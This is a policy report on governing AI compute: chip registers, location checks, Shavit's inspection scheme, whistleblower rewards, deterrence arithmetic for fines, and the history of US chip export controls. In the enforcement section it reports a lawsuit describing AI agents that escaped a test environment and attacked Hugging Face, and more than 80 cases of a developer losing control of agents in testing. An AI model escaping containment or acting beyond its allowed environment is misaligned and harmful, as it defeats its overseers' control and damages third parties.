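A cloud provider's records cover only the chips it rents out. A register would list the owner and location of every advanced chip, including those that developers own. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown, would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, owners would need permission to resell chips, and any data centre that trained AI would enter basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database.

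A register of chips is easiest to start at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Each company that handled a chip would then record passing it on, and whoever held it last would have to account for it if it disappeared. Chips already in use would be harder to register, because someone would have to trace them.

Governments have moved separately toward parts of such a register. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, required American companies to report the location and capacity of their largest computing clusters.

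Satellite images and power data can help to find unregistered data centres. Governments can often collect this information without the developer's cooperation, but it reveals little about what happens inside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Power data is therefore better grounds for inspecting a site than for penalising its owner.

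### Location checks on chips

Checking a chip's location can help confirm its entry in a register. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which trusted servers at known locations send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server. The paper rates this method as not invasive, since it reveals nothing about the chip's work. It rates audits of how much capacity cloud providers supply to each customer as relatively invasive.

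The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips that leave the United States. On December 3, 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, but this one was not yet law. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions against remote access by Chinese companies.

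Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would choose the tracking method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version of the bill that gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lists "periodic on-site audits" among the acceptable methods. Rehman argues that a year is too long and that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear arms control. The bill would also require chip makers to report to the government any credible information that their chips had reached a prohibited user, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

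The debate over the bill shows how a supplier's private information can affect a rule's design. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On November 30, the company announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. It also signalled that it was open to supporting government limits on exporting such chips to American adversaries, which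 The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter export controls.

Location tracking is more useful for export control than for limiting training. It can show that a chip is in a Texas data centre, where it is supposed to be, but not whether the chip is being used in a training run that breaks the rules.

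### Shavit's scheme for verifying training

The best-known plan for answering that harder question comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shavit wanted a government to be able to confirm that nobody had carried out a forbidden training run, even if it distrusted the companies or countries that owned the chips, and without seeing their models or data. The scheme works as follows:

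1. Governments track chips from the factory and keep a directory of who owns each one.
2. Software on each chip occasionally, at random moments, copies the part of the AI model in the chip's memory. The owner keeps the copy. The chip keeps a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing its contents.
3. The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and saved versions of the model from along the way.
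4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They confirm each chip's identity, look for signs of tampering and read its hashes.
5. For each hash, the owner has to produce a transcript that explains it. The two sides use a small, isolated group of computers that both trust to repeat parts of the training and see whether the results match.
6. The same computers check the transcript against the rules, such as a limit on training compute or a ban on certain data. The inspectors learn the result but never see the transcript itself.

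Inspectors need to find only one chip with evidence of the forbidden run. If a share q of the owner's chips hold such evidence and inspectors examine s of them,

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^s

If one chip in a hundred holds evidence, inspecting 230 chips at random gives a 90% chance of finding some, whether the owner has 100,000 chips or ten million.

The number of inspections needed therefore depends heavily on how small a run the rules cover. Shavit calculates that, with ten million H100s in the world, catching every run the size of GPT-3's (about 3 × 10^23 FLOP) within a month, with 90% probability, would take 2.4 million inspections a year. For runs of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 6,000 would be enough. That probability is guaranteed only for runs at least twice the stated size, so a regulator would have to set its target below the legal limit.

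Shavit also estimates how many inspectors a limit near 10^25 FLOP would require. Ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need 232,000 inspections a year, which 232 inspectors could do if each examined 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's ten million chips are equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, and at recent growth rates the world has probably passed 30 million since then. But even several times as many inspectors would cost little compared with the chips.

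Shavit presented the scheme as a design with open problems, which were bigger obstacles than finding inspection staff. The hardest was proving that a transcript is genuine, because existing methods had no guarantee of security. Chips also could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would need an exemption. The scheme would then cover only chips whose owners allowed inspectors to monitor them. Many older chips also lacked the necessary security features.

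### What is ready and what is only proposed

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a wider set of tools and divides the problem into four tasks: confirming that declared work is what the developer says it is, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres aren't secretly doing other large jobs, and that there are no hidden data centres. A violator will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in three of the tasks but only 30% in the fourth, the whole system is only about 30% effective.

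The paper describes six methods that could each, if fully developed, cover all four tasks.

| Method | How it would work | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own work | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Network taps | Separate devices read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measured activity with declared work and repeat samples of it | Unsolved technical problems |
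| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use, but effectiveness is unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Has precedents, but effectiveness is unclear |
| National intelligence | Governments collect evidence themselves | Has precedents, but other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think the three technical methods could eventually give strong evidence, but expect that violators could get around them until there is much more research, testing and new equipment. Precise monitoring from outside the chips might require one device per chip, or millions in total. They consider satellite images, financial audits, data-centre inspections and automatic classification of workloads useful supplements, but not sufficient on their own.

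Two papers from 2026 add detail without changing the overall judgement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. This could help show what a known cluster did, but the paper leaves hidden clusters to other methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to verify and enforce international agreements, but considers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial difficulties. Location checks are the technical method closest to wide use, but they establish where chips are, which is the easiest thing to verify.

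### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Until the technical methods mature, a regulator has to rely largely on people inside the companies. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a developer for weeks or months. They can examine models before release and see how the company divides its compute. This access would reveal the kind of hidden progress that undermined cooperation in the race models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators. METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data show that an insider can learn much more than someone who reads only the company's public reports.

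A company that invites evaluators in can usually decide what they see and publish. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. A law could reduce this pressure by letting the regulator choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on all developers, and receive their full findings even if the public version leaves out trade secrets.

Whistleblowers can report violations without the company's cooperation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation (an illustrative figure), there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. With only 20 people, the chance would be 18%. Whistleblowing may therefore become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer employees know what a training run involves.

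Employees also need to know what their company has told the regulator, or they can't recognise a false report. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of these declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. They propose keeping the programme private and limited to agreed subjects, so that staff can report a violation without revealing company secrets.

In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill along these lines, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, and sent it to the House, though it covers chip smuggling rather than training. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* explains that the bill would pay people 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information, protect their identities, forbid employers to retaliate, and require an investigation of credible reports within 60 days.

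### When honesty is the best choice

Information is more useful to a regulator when two parties report it separately, provided they don't coordinate. Developer A in the opening example could save $60 million by understating its training run. If the regulator audits one report in five at random, the fine has to exceed $300 million to deter this. The regulator could instead require A's cloud provider to report how many chips A used and for how long, and audit every mismatch. If the provider is honest, A can then expect to be caught, so a fine just above $60 million is enough.

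A might offer the provider part of its $60 million to submit a matching false report. The regulator would then have to rely on random audits again, so it needs to make the provider liable too. If A's fine is $250 million, any fine above $50 million for the provider makes lying unprofitable for the two together.

The provider may stay silent even if nobody pays it to. If it earns $200 million a year from A and expects to lose that business by reporting a discrepancy, a $50 million reward won't persuade it to report. A better rule would require every provider to automatically send the same records for every large customer. No manager would then have to decide whether to accuse a client, and A would gain nothing by moving to another provider under the same rule.

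Checking a developer's report against its compute provider's doesn't work when one company owns both. The regulator then needs another source, such as the chip manufacturer, the power company or an employee. Rewards work particularly well for employees. A 10% share of a $400 million fine is $40 million, which would outweigh most people's fear for their careers but is small compared with a provider's income from a frontier developer. The Senate bill provides rewards only when information leads to successful enforcement, which discourages false accusations.

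Regulators may need to offer a safe harbour, a promise of lighter treatment for companies that come forward after breaking a rule. Suppose A discovers that it mistakenly under-reported the size of its training run. If it keeps quiet, it faces a one-in-five chance of a $400 million fine, an expected cost of $80 million. If it comes forward, it must pay $60 million for safety tests plus any fine. A will therefore come forward only if the fine for a voluntary correction is below $20 million. The offer has to end once an inspection begins, because otherwise developers could wait to see whether they would be caught.

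The American rule on rented chips may discourage data centres from reporting honestly. BIS maintains that its ban on providing computing power to Chinese companies has applied since 2023, although its earlier advice suggested otherwise. A data centre that answers truthfully about its past customers might therefore be admitting to a violation. The rule gives operators that already serve these companies 90 days to obtain a licence, but a clear promise about how past conduct will be treated would make it safer to answer honestly.

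A company that must report only what it knows also has a reason not to find out more. The BIS rule partly corrects this by treating a data centre's refusal to provide information as a warning sign. Shavit similarly argues that refusing to cooperate with an inspection would itself suggest guilt.

### Secrets, privacy and surveillance

Developers often most want to hide the information that is most valuable to a regulator. Records of chip use can reveal when a developer's next model is due, and some of the cloud providers that hold these records sell competing models. Heim and colleagues would limit what is revealed by having providers keep most records private and report only large runs or suspected violations. Shavit proposes isolated computers that would give inspectors only a result. These would protect developers' information further, but they don't yet exist at the necessary scale.

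Privacy problems increase when checks cover ordinary customers. An American proposal to verify the identity of every foreign cloud customer drew criticism for this reason. A rule limited to frontier training would mostly affect large companies. Reporting on foreign customers also raises legal conflicts, and European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that if a customer's government is an ally, providers could report the customer to that government, which could then share some of the information.

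Critics of Plan A have called its register and inspections an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States regulates addictive medicines much the same way, with registered factories, inspected pharmacies and a database of sales. American rules from January 2026 already require chip makers to check their customers and their customers' customers. The comparison with medicines is persuasive for rules that cover a few chip factories and large data centres. A risk is that such rules would also burden people who have done nothing wrong, as the medicine controls do through paperwork and occasional shortages.

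The objection is stronger if a cap has to fall as algorithms improve, because inspectors must then monitor smaller and smaller users. Plan A might require limits on consumer chips if their production roughly doubled. Shavit would exclude personal computers, arguing that policing them would be ethically unacceptable, and accepts that some smaller training runs would then go undetected.

Even monitoring that covers only large companies could give the people who run it too much power. Baker and colleagues are especially wary of systems that can both detect a violation and shut down the chips, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown. They also decline to recommend better lie detectors, which would make interviews more reliable but would be easy for governments to abuse.

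## Setting inspections and penalties so that cheating does not pay

A developer willing to mislead a regulator will weigh what it could gain by cheating against what it expects to lose if inspectors find out. The regulator can make cheating less attractive by inspecting more often or raising penalties. The figures below are illustrative, except for legal maximums and the facts of real cases.

### The deterrence condition

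The economist Gary Becker traced the basic rule to a parking decision. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, recalls being late for a student's examination in the 1960s, weighing the price of a car park against the chance and size of a ticket, and parking illegally on the street. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) applied this reasoning to crime in general. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, cheating stops paying when

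chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

The probability of detection has to account for every step until the offender pays the fine. If inspectors discover half of all breaches and courts uphold two-thirds of the fines, the chance that an offender pays is one in three.

Suppose a developer's published safety plan commits it to halting a training run for tests. It skips the halt and wins a lead over its rivals worth $500 million. If the maximum fine is $1 million, no detection rate is high enough, because even a certain fine leaves the developer $499 million ahead. If the fine is 3% of a $50 billion turnover, or $1.5 billion, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough. If the developer must also give up the gain, the condition becomes

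chance of detection × (penalty + gain) ≥ gain from cheating

and one chance in four is enough.

A regulator could instead base the penalty on the harm. Friedman (1981) quotes Richard Posner's rule that the best penalty is the social cost of the act divided by the probability of imposing the penalty. If skipping the tests does $1 billion of expected harm and the chance of detection is one in four, the fine should be $4 billion. But if the regulator underestimates the harm at $300 million, the fine falls to $1.2 billion. The developer then expects to pay $300 million for a lead worth $500 million, so it cheats. Since nobody can measure the risk of an AI disaster well, it is safer to make sure the expected penalty at least cancels the gain.

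The money a developer spends on hiding a breach also reduces its gain from the breach, whether or not inspectors find out. Rahman estimated in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026) that evasion would be cheap if the threshold were low and far more expensive if it were high.

### What the law can take

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only the state's attorney general can sue.

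New York's RAISE Act will punish the same failings with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large developer that fails to file the required ownership statement faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

The EU's maximum is much higher. *Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The next table applies these maximums to the $500 million lead.

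| Maximum fine | Detection needed if the developer keeps the gain | Detection needed if it forfeits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, and a first violation in New York) | Impossible | 99.8% |
| $3 million (later violations in New York) | Impossible | 99.4% |
| $10 million (earlier versions of both state bills, for a first violation) | Impossible | 98% |
| $1.5 billion (EU, for a company with a $50 billion turnover) | 33% | 25% |

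California and New York both lowered their maximum penalties before finishing their laws. A California Legislature analysis lists the cut from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to SB 53, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's cut from $10 million and $30 million. The higher amounts would have made little difference given how much a company could gain by cheating. Prosecutors could try to count one episode as many violations, but they would need 500 in California, or 168 in New York, for the penalties to match that gain.

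The state fines are better suited to enforcing reporting requirements than a cap on training, for which they would be far too small. A developer that saves $200,000 by not writing a report has no reason to risk a $1 million fine if the chance of detection is above one in five.

The EU's fine can also be too small to deter cheating. A developer whose turnover has just grown from $10 billion to $50 billion would pay at most $300 million, because the 3% limit is based on the previous year's turnover. A new company with no revenue would pay at most €15 million, however much its investors had given it to spend on chips. The actual fine may be below the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

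The EU sets the same maximum fine for developers that supply misleading information or refuse access to a model. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide could refuse inspection and pay a smaller fine.

The Commission must also show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which gives honest developers some protection. Wrongful fines weaken deterrence because developers who comply may be punished anyway. If the regulator wrongly fined 2% of compliant developers, the detection rate needed for a $1.5 billion fine to deter cheating would rise from 33% to 35%.

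### Enforcement so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, and campaigners were urging it to go as far as imposing fines and removing models from the market.

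Fining American companies also carries a political risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July. If developers think such threats will stop the Commission from fining them, they will expect a smaller penalty than the law allows. Soares also quotes researchers and campaigners who warned that the regime's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate.

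On November 16, California sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance over the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that had escaped a test environment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's claim that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

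In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint describes more than 80 times when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state's other demands matter much more. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

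OpenAI itself gave the attorney general's office the figure of more than 80. Other developers may now be less willing to volunteer such information, which is another reason to offer a safe harbour.

### The inspection game

The deterrence condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but a regulator decides how often to inspect based on how much cheating it expects. A simple game shows how inspection and cheating affect each other.

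An inspection costs $50 million and always reveals cheating in time to stop the run. A developer caught cheating loses its $500 million gain and pays a $1.5 billion fine. If nobody inspects, cheating does $1 billion of expected harm to the public. The regulator wants to minimise the public's losses, including the cost of inspections, and does not count the fine as a benefit.

| | Developer complies | Developer cheats |
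|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Developer: 0. Public: −$50 million | Developer: −$1,500 million. Public: −$50 million |
| Regulator does not inspect | Developer: 0. Public: 0 | Developer: +$500 million. Public: −$1,000 million |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would comply, and the inspections would be a waste of money. If the regulator therefore stopped inspecting, the developer would cheat, and inspections would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium both sides have to be unpredictable, each choosing at random with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options:

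- inspection rate = gain / (gain + fine) = 500 / 2,000 = 25%
- cheating rate = cost of inspection / harm prevented = 50 / 1,000 = 5%

The fine appears only in the formula for the inspection rate. If the government doubles the fine to $3 billion, the inspection rate falls to 14% and the developer still cheats 5% of the time. A larger fine at first makes cheating less attractive, but the regulator responds by inspecting less, until cheating is as attractive as before.

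| Fine | Inspection rate | Cheating rate | Cheating that goes undetected | Public's average loss | Average loss if the regulator commits to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | $50 million | $25 million |
| $1.5 billion | 25% | 5% | 3.75% | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| $3 billion | 14% | 5% | 4.3% | $50 million | $7.1 million |

A higher fine increases undetected cheating, because the number of cheats stays the same and the regulator catches fewer of them. The public's savings on inspections exactly offset the extra harm.

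The result is less extreme if the regulator counts the fine as a benefit, for instance because the money goes into its budget. It then has more reason to inspect, and the cheating rate is 2% with the $1.5 billion fine and 1.25% with the $3 billion one. Doubling the fine cuts cheating by 38%, but still cuts inspections more, by 43%. A regulator that keeps the money also has a reason to look for technical breaches by rich companies.

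Cheaper and more reliable inspections reduce cheating. If an inspection cost $25 million instead of $50 million, the cheating rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%. If inspections caught only half of the cheats they examined, the regulator would have to inspect 50% of the time to keep the developer indifferent between cheating and complying, and the cheating rate would rise to 10%. This is a strong argument for paying for better monitoring before raising fines.

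The result changes if the regulator publicly commits to inspecting just over 25% of runs and the developer believes it. Cheating is then no longer profitable, so the developer complies every time, and the public pays only for the inspections, about $12.5 million on average. A larger fine is now useful, because it lowers the inspection rate the regulator has to promise.

A promise to keep inspecting is hard to keep because inspections that deter cheating find nothing, and a finance ministry will ask why it is paying for them. A law could fix the inspection rate, choose which training runs to inspect by a public random draw, and charge the cost to developers. New York's law already makes large developers share the cost of running the office that oversees them. With only five or six frontier developers, a regulator could also inspect all of them. At $50 million each, that would cost at most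 $300 million, less than the value of the lead in the example.

The cheating rate is better understood as how often developers in this position would take the risk, given what they believe about the regulator, because real developers don't decide at random. The game also assumes that both sides know the gain from cheating, the harm it does and the cost of inspection, but usually only the developer knows its gain.

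### Where fines fail

A company can't pay a fine larger than what it has. If a developer can pay at most $1 billion in total, the chance of detection has to be at least 50% to deter it from seeking the $500 million lead, even if the law allows a far larger fine. If it can pay only $400 million, no detection rate is high enough. The problem is worst for a developer that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind, because it will have nothing left to pay a fine with if cheating fails, and so has little to lose by trying.

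A court may also be unable to take back some of the prize. It can order a developer to hand over profits, but the developer's researchers will remember what they learned from the forbidden run, and customers it won may stay. If the court could recover only half of the $500 million, deterring cheating with a $1.5 billion fine would require a 29% chance of detection instead of 25%, but full recovery is essential when the fine is small.

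Waiting until harm occurs to penalize a developer is worse still, because the developer in the opening example could pay for only 2% of the damage from a disaster. Penalties therefore have to apply when a developer breaks the rule, whether or not a disaster follows.

Late discovery weakens fines. A $1.5 billion fine that arrives five years later is worth about $930 million today if the developer discounts the future at 10% a year, so the chance of detection has to be 54% instead of 33% to deter cheating. The model may also be finished and in use by the time the cheating is discovered. If inspectors visited at random times, once a year on average, they would have only a 16% chance of arriving during the 64-day training run in the first worked example.

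A flat fine also does nothing to limit the size of a breach, because a developer that exceeds a cap by 10% pays the same as one that exceeds it tenfold. The penalty should rise with the excess compute, so that a developer already over the cap still has a reason to stop.

### Remedies other than fines

| Remedy | What the cheat loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the run | The model and the lead it would bring | Works only before training ends |
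| Withdrawing compute | Time in the race | Can harm customers and help rivals |
| Personal liability | Executives' money, careers or freedom | Hard to prove who knew |
| Bond posted in advance | Money the regulator already holds | Ties up capital and can exclude small developers |
| Compulsory insurance | Higher premiums for riskier work | Insurers may be unable to cover the worst losses |

Stopping a training run denies the developer the finished model, so it works even against a bankrupt developer. The run must be detected quickly, and automatic records from cloud companies are more useful for this than annual inspections. The EU's powers apply more easily to finished models. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that in extreme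 cases the Commission can have models withdrawn or recalled. However, if a model was available for anyone to download, a recall cannot retrieve the copies.

Withdrawing compute delays a developer, which may matter more to it than losing money. By Gan's numbers, each month of delay costs a developer racing its rivals 2.75% of everything it stands to gain. If that is $100 billion, a three-month suspension would cost about $8 billion, more than five times the $1.5 billion fine. But the same chips serve customers, who have done nothing wrong, and a government that relies on the developer's models may hesitate to cut it off. Suspending only training would avoid most of this harm, provided inspectors could distinguish training from running models for customers. Cloud companies could enforce a suspension on rented chips. For chips that a developer owns, the regulator would need inspectors on site.

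Personal liability is needed because the people who decide to cheat may collect a bonus while shareholders pay the fine. To deter an executive who would gain a $20 million bonus from cheating and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the personal penalty needs to be at least $60 million on top of losing the bonus. Few people could pay that, so the law might have to rely on bans from the industry or, for deliberate fraud, prison. States have begun to look beyond the company in other AI cases. For example, the Florida Attorney General's complaint about harm to ChatGPT users makes allegations against Sam Altman as well as OpenAI. Personal liability could lead executives to avoid learning what their staff are doing. A law can reduce that risk by requiring a named executive to certify each report after making reasonable checks.

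A bond solves the problem of collecting the penalty. The developer deposits the money before the run and gets it back after passing inspection. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the bond has to be $1.5 billion if the developer also forfeits its gain, or $2 billion if it doesn't. If tying up the money costs 5% a year, a six-month bond of $1.5 billion would cost an honest developer about $38 million. Smaller developers might not be able to raise that much, so the bond should depend on the size of the run. An independent body should decide whether the developer gets its money back, because a regulator that could keep the bond would have a reason to find a breach.

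Insurance could make developers pay for risk before a disaster happens. In the opening example, $60 million of testing would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. If the developer has to insure against only the first $10 billion of damage, testing reduces a fair premium by $10 million, so the developer won't do it. The required cover has to reach $60 billion before testing pays for itself, and the insurer must be able to pay out that much. The insurer also has to verify the tests, or it won't lower the premium for them. The law should allow insurance to compensate victims but not to pay the developer's fines, because that would shift the penalty to the insurer and weaken deterrence.

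## Controlling chip sales: how suppliers and excluded developers respond

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls are the longest-running control on compute, so they provide the best evidence of how companies behave under one. They are meant to keep American developers ahead of Chinese ones, whereas a cap or a tax is meant to slow every developer. But suppliers that lose customers and developers that lose chips have the same options as under any other control: comply, redesign, lobby, evade or find a substitute.

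### Four years of rules and responses

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the rules up to September 2025. The table continues the account to the end of 2026.

| Date | American rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips | Nvidia offered China the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | New performance measures that covered the A800 and H800 | Nvidia announced the H20, with less processing power but fast memory |
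| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, covering sales worldwide | The next administration dropped it in May |
| Spring 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Nvidia began work on two more chips for China, the B30 and B40 |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government | Chinese authorities discouraged purchases of the H20 and in effect blacklisted the B40 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200, with a 25% tariff | The US approved nearly 880,000 chips by May, but none had shipped |
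| November 2026 | Licences for chips that Chinese companies would rent abroad in large numbers, and for sales to several more countries | Nvidia said a day later that it had stopped shipping licensed data-centre chips to China |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these. It exempted 18 close partners of the United States from licensing, while exporters could expect to be refused a licence for China, Russia and North Korea. In most other countries, it limited the total computing power that each company could install, with easier approval for data centres the government had vetted. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips, or time on them, through third countries. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule only in November 2026, and for those 18 months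 companies were unsure which parts still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) governs sales of the H200. It measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The H200 has the same processor with more memory, and is below the rule's limit of 21,000. The exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers, and that China gets no more than half as many of each product as American customers do. An independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users of the chips.

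The exporter knows its order book far better than the government does, and it profits if the government approves the sale. The Institute for Progress found strong evidence that making new H200s for China would take capacity from American customers, because all the leading American chips share at least one scarce input, such as advanced memory. Selling chips that Nvidia had already made would not have this effect, so the approvals don't prove that anyone certified something false, but they do show how much the condition depends on information that only the supplier has.

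The government collects the 25% payment as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for their compulsory test. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) attributes this to the Constitution's ban on export taxes and the export control law's ban on fees in connection with licence applications. Most chips for domestic use are exempt from the tariff. The Service considers the arrangement legally debatable, but notes that the companies paying the tariff have little reason to challenge it, since the government could refuse them licences in response.

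The payment also weakens the control's incentives, because it rises only with the value of a sale and not with its danger, as a corrective tax would. On $2.4 billion of sales in a quarter, the government would collect about $600 million, which gives it a reason to approve the next order regardless of the buyer.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule took effect on November 19. It restricts rentals and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user has an American parent company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

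Congress may go further. Eastland reports that the annual defence bill is expected to include a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200. Another measure would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

### Chips built to the limit

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if both its processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips were above the limits. Nvidia reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and could leave the processing speed unchanged. Slower links slow training when thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly exchange results, but good software can recover some of the lost speed.

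Any threshold encourages this kind of bunching. Like Nvidia, AMD adjusted its chips to fall just below the limits, and the Chinese memory maker ChangXin reportedly recalculated its products' features to escape the same rule.

In 2023 the government replaced the test for links between chips with limits on total processing performance and on performance relative to a chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power but very fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. Those two uses have since become less distinct, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning both require a model to produce huge amounts of text. The 2026 rule also limits memory speed.

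Chinese buyers could get each redesigned chip until the government required a licence for it. The H800 was available for part of 2023, and the H20 for well over a year. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek relied on H800s for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous in early 2025.

Nvidia would not have built any of these chips without the controls, so what Chinese developers lost should be measured against the H100s they would otherwise have bought. The 2022 limit reduced processing power per chip only a little, while the 2023 limit removed most of it. FDD (2026), an American think tank that argues against the H200 sales, calculates that the H200 is six times as powerful as the other American chips that China may buy. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is therefore evidence about the looser 2022 limit,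 and only weak evidence of what a Chinese company could do with H20s alone.

### What a lost market costs a supplier

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. About 2% of this, $2.4 billion, came from licensed data-centre chips for China. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* puts China's earlier share of the company's revenue at roughly 13%.

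If China had kept that 13% share and Nvidia's other sales had been the same, Nvidia's revenue from China would have been about $17 billion in the quarter. The controls and China's own restrictions together would therefore have cost it up to $15 billion. But if Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, customers elsewhere bought the chips that China didn't, and the loss was close to zero. The Institute for Progress's evidence on scarce capacity suggests the loss was nearer to zero.

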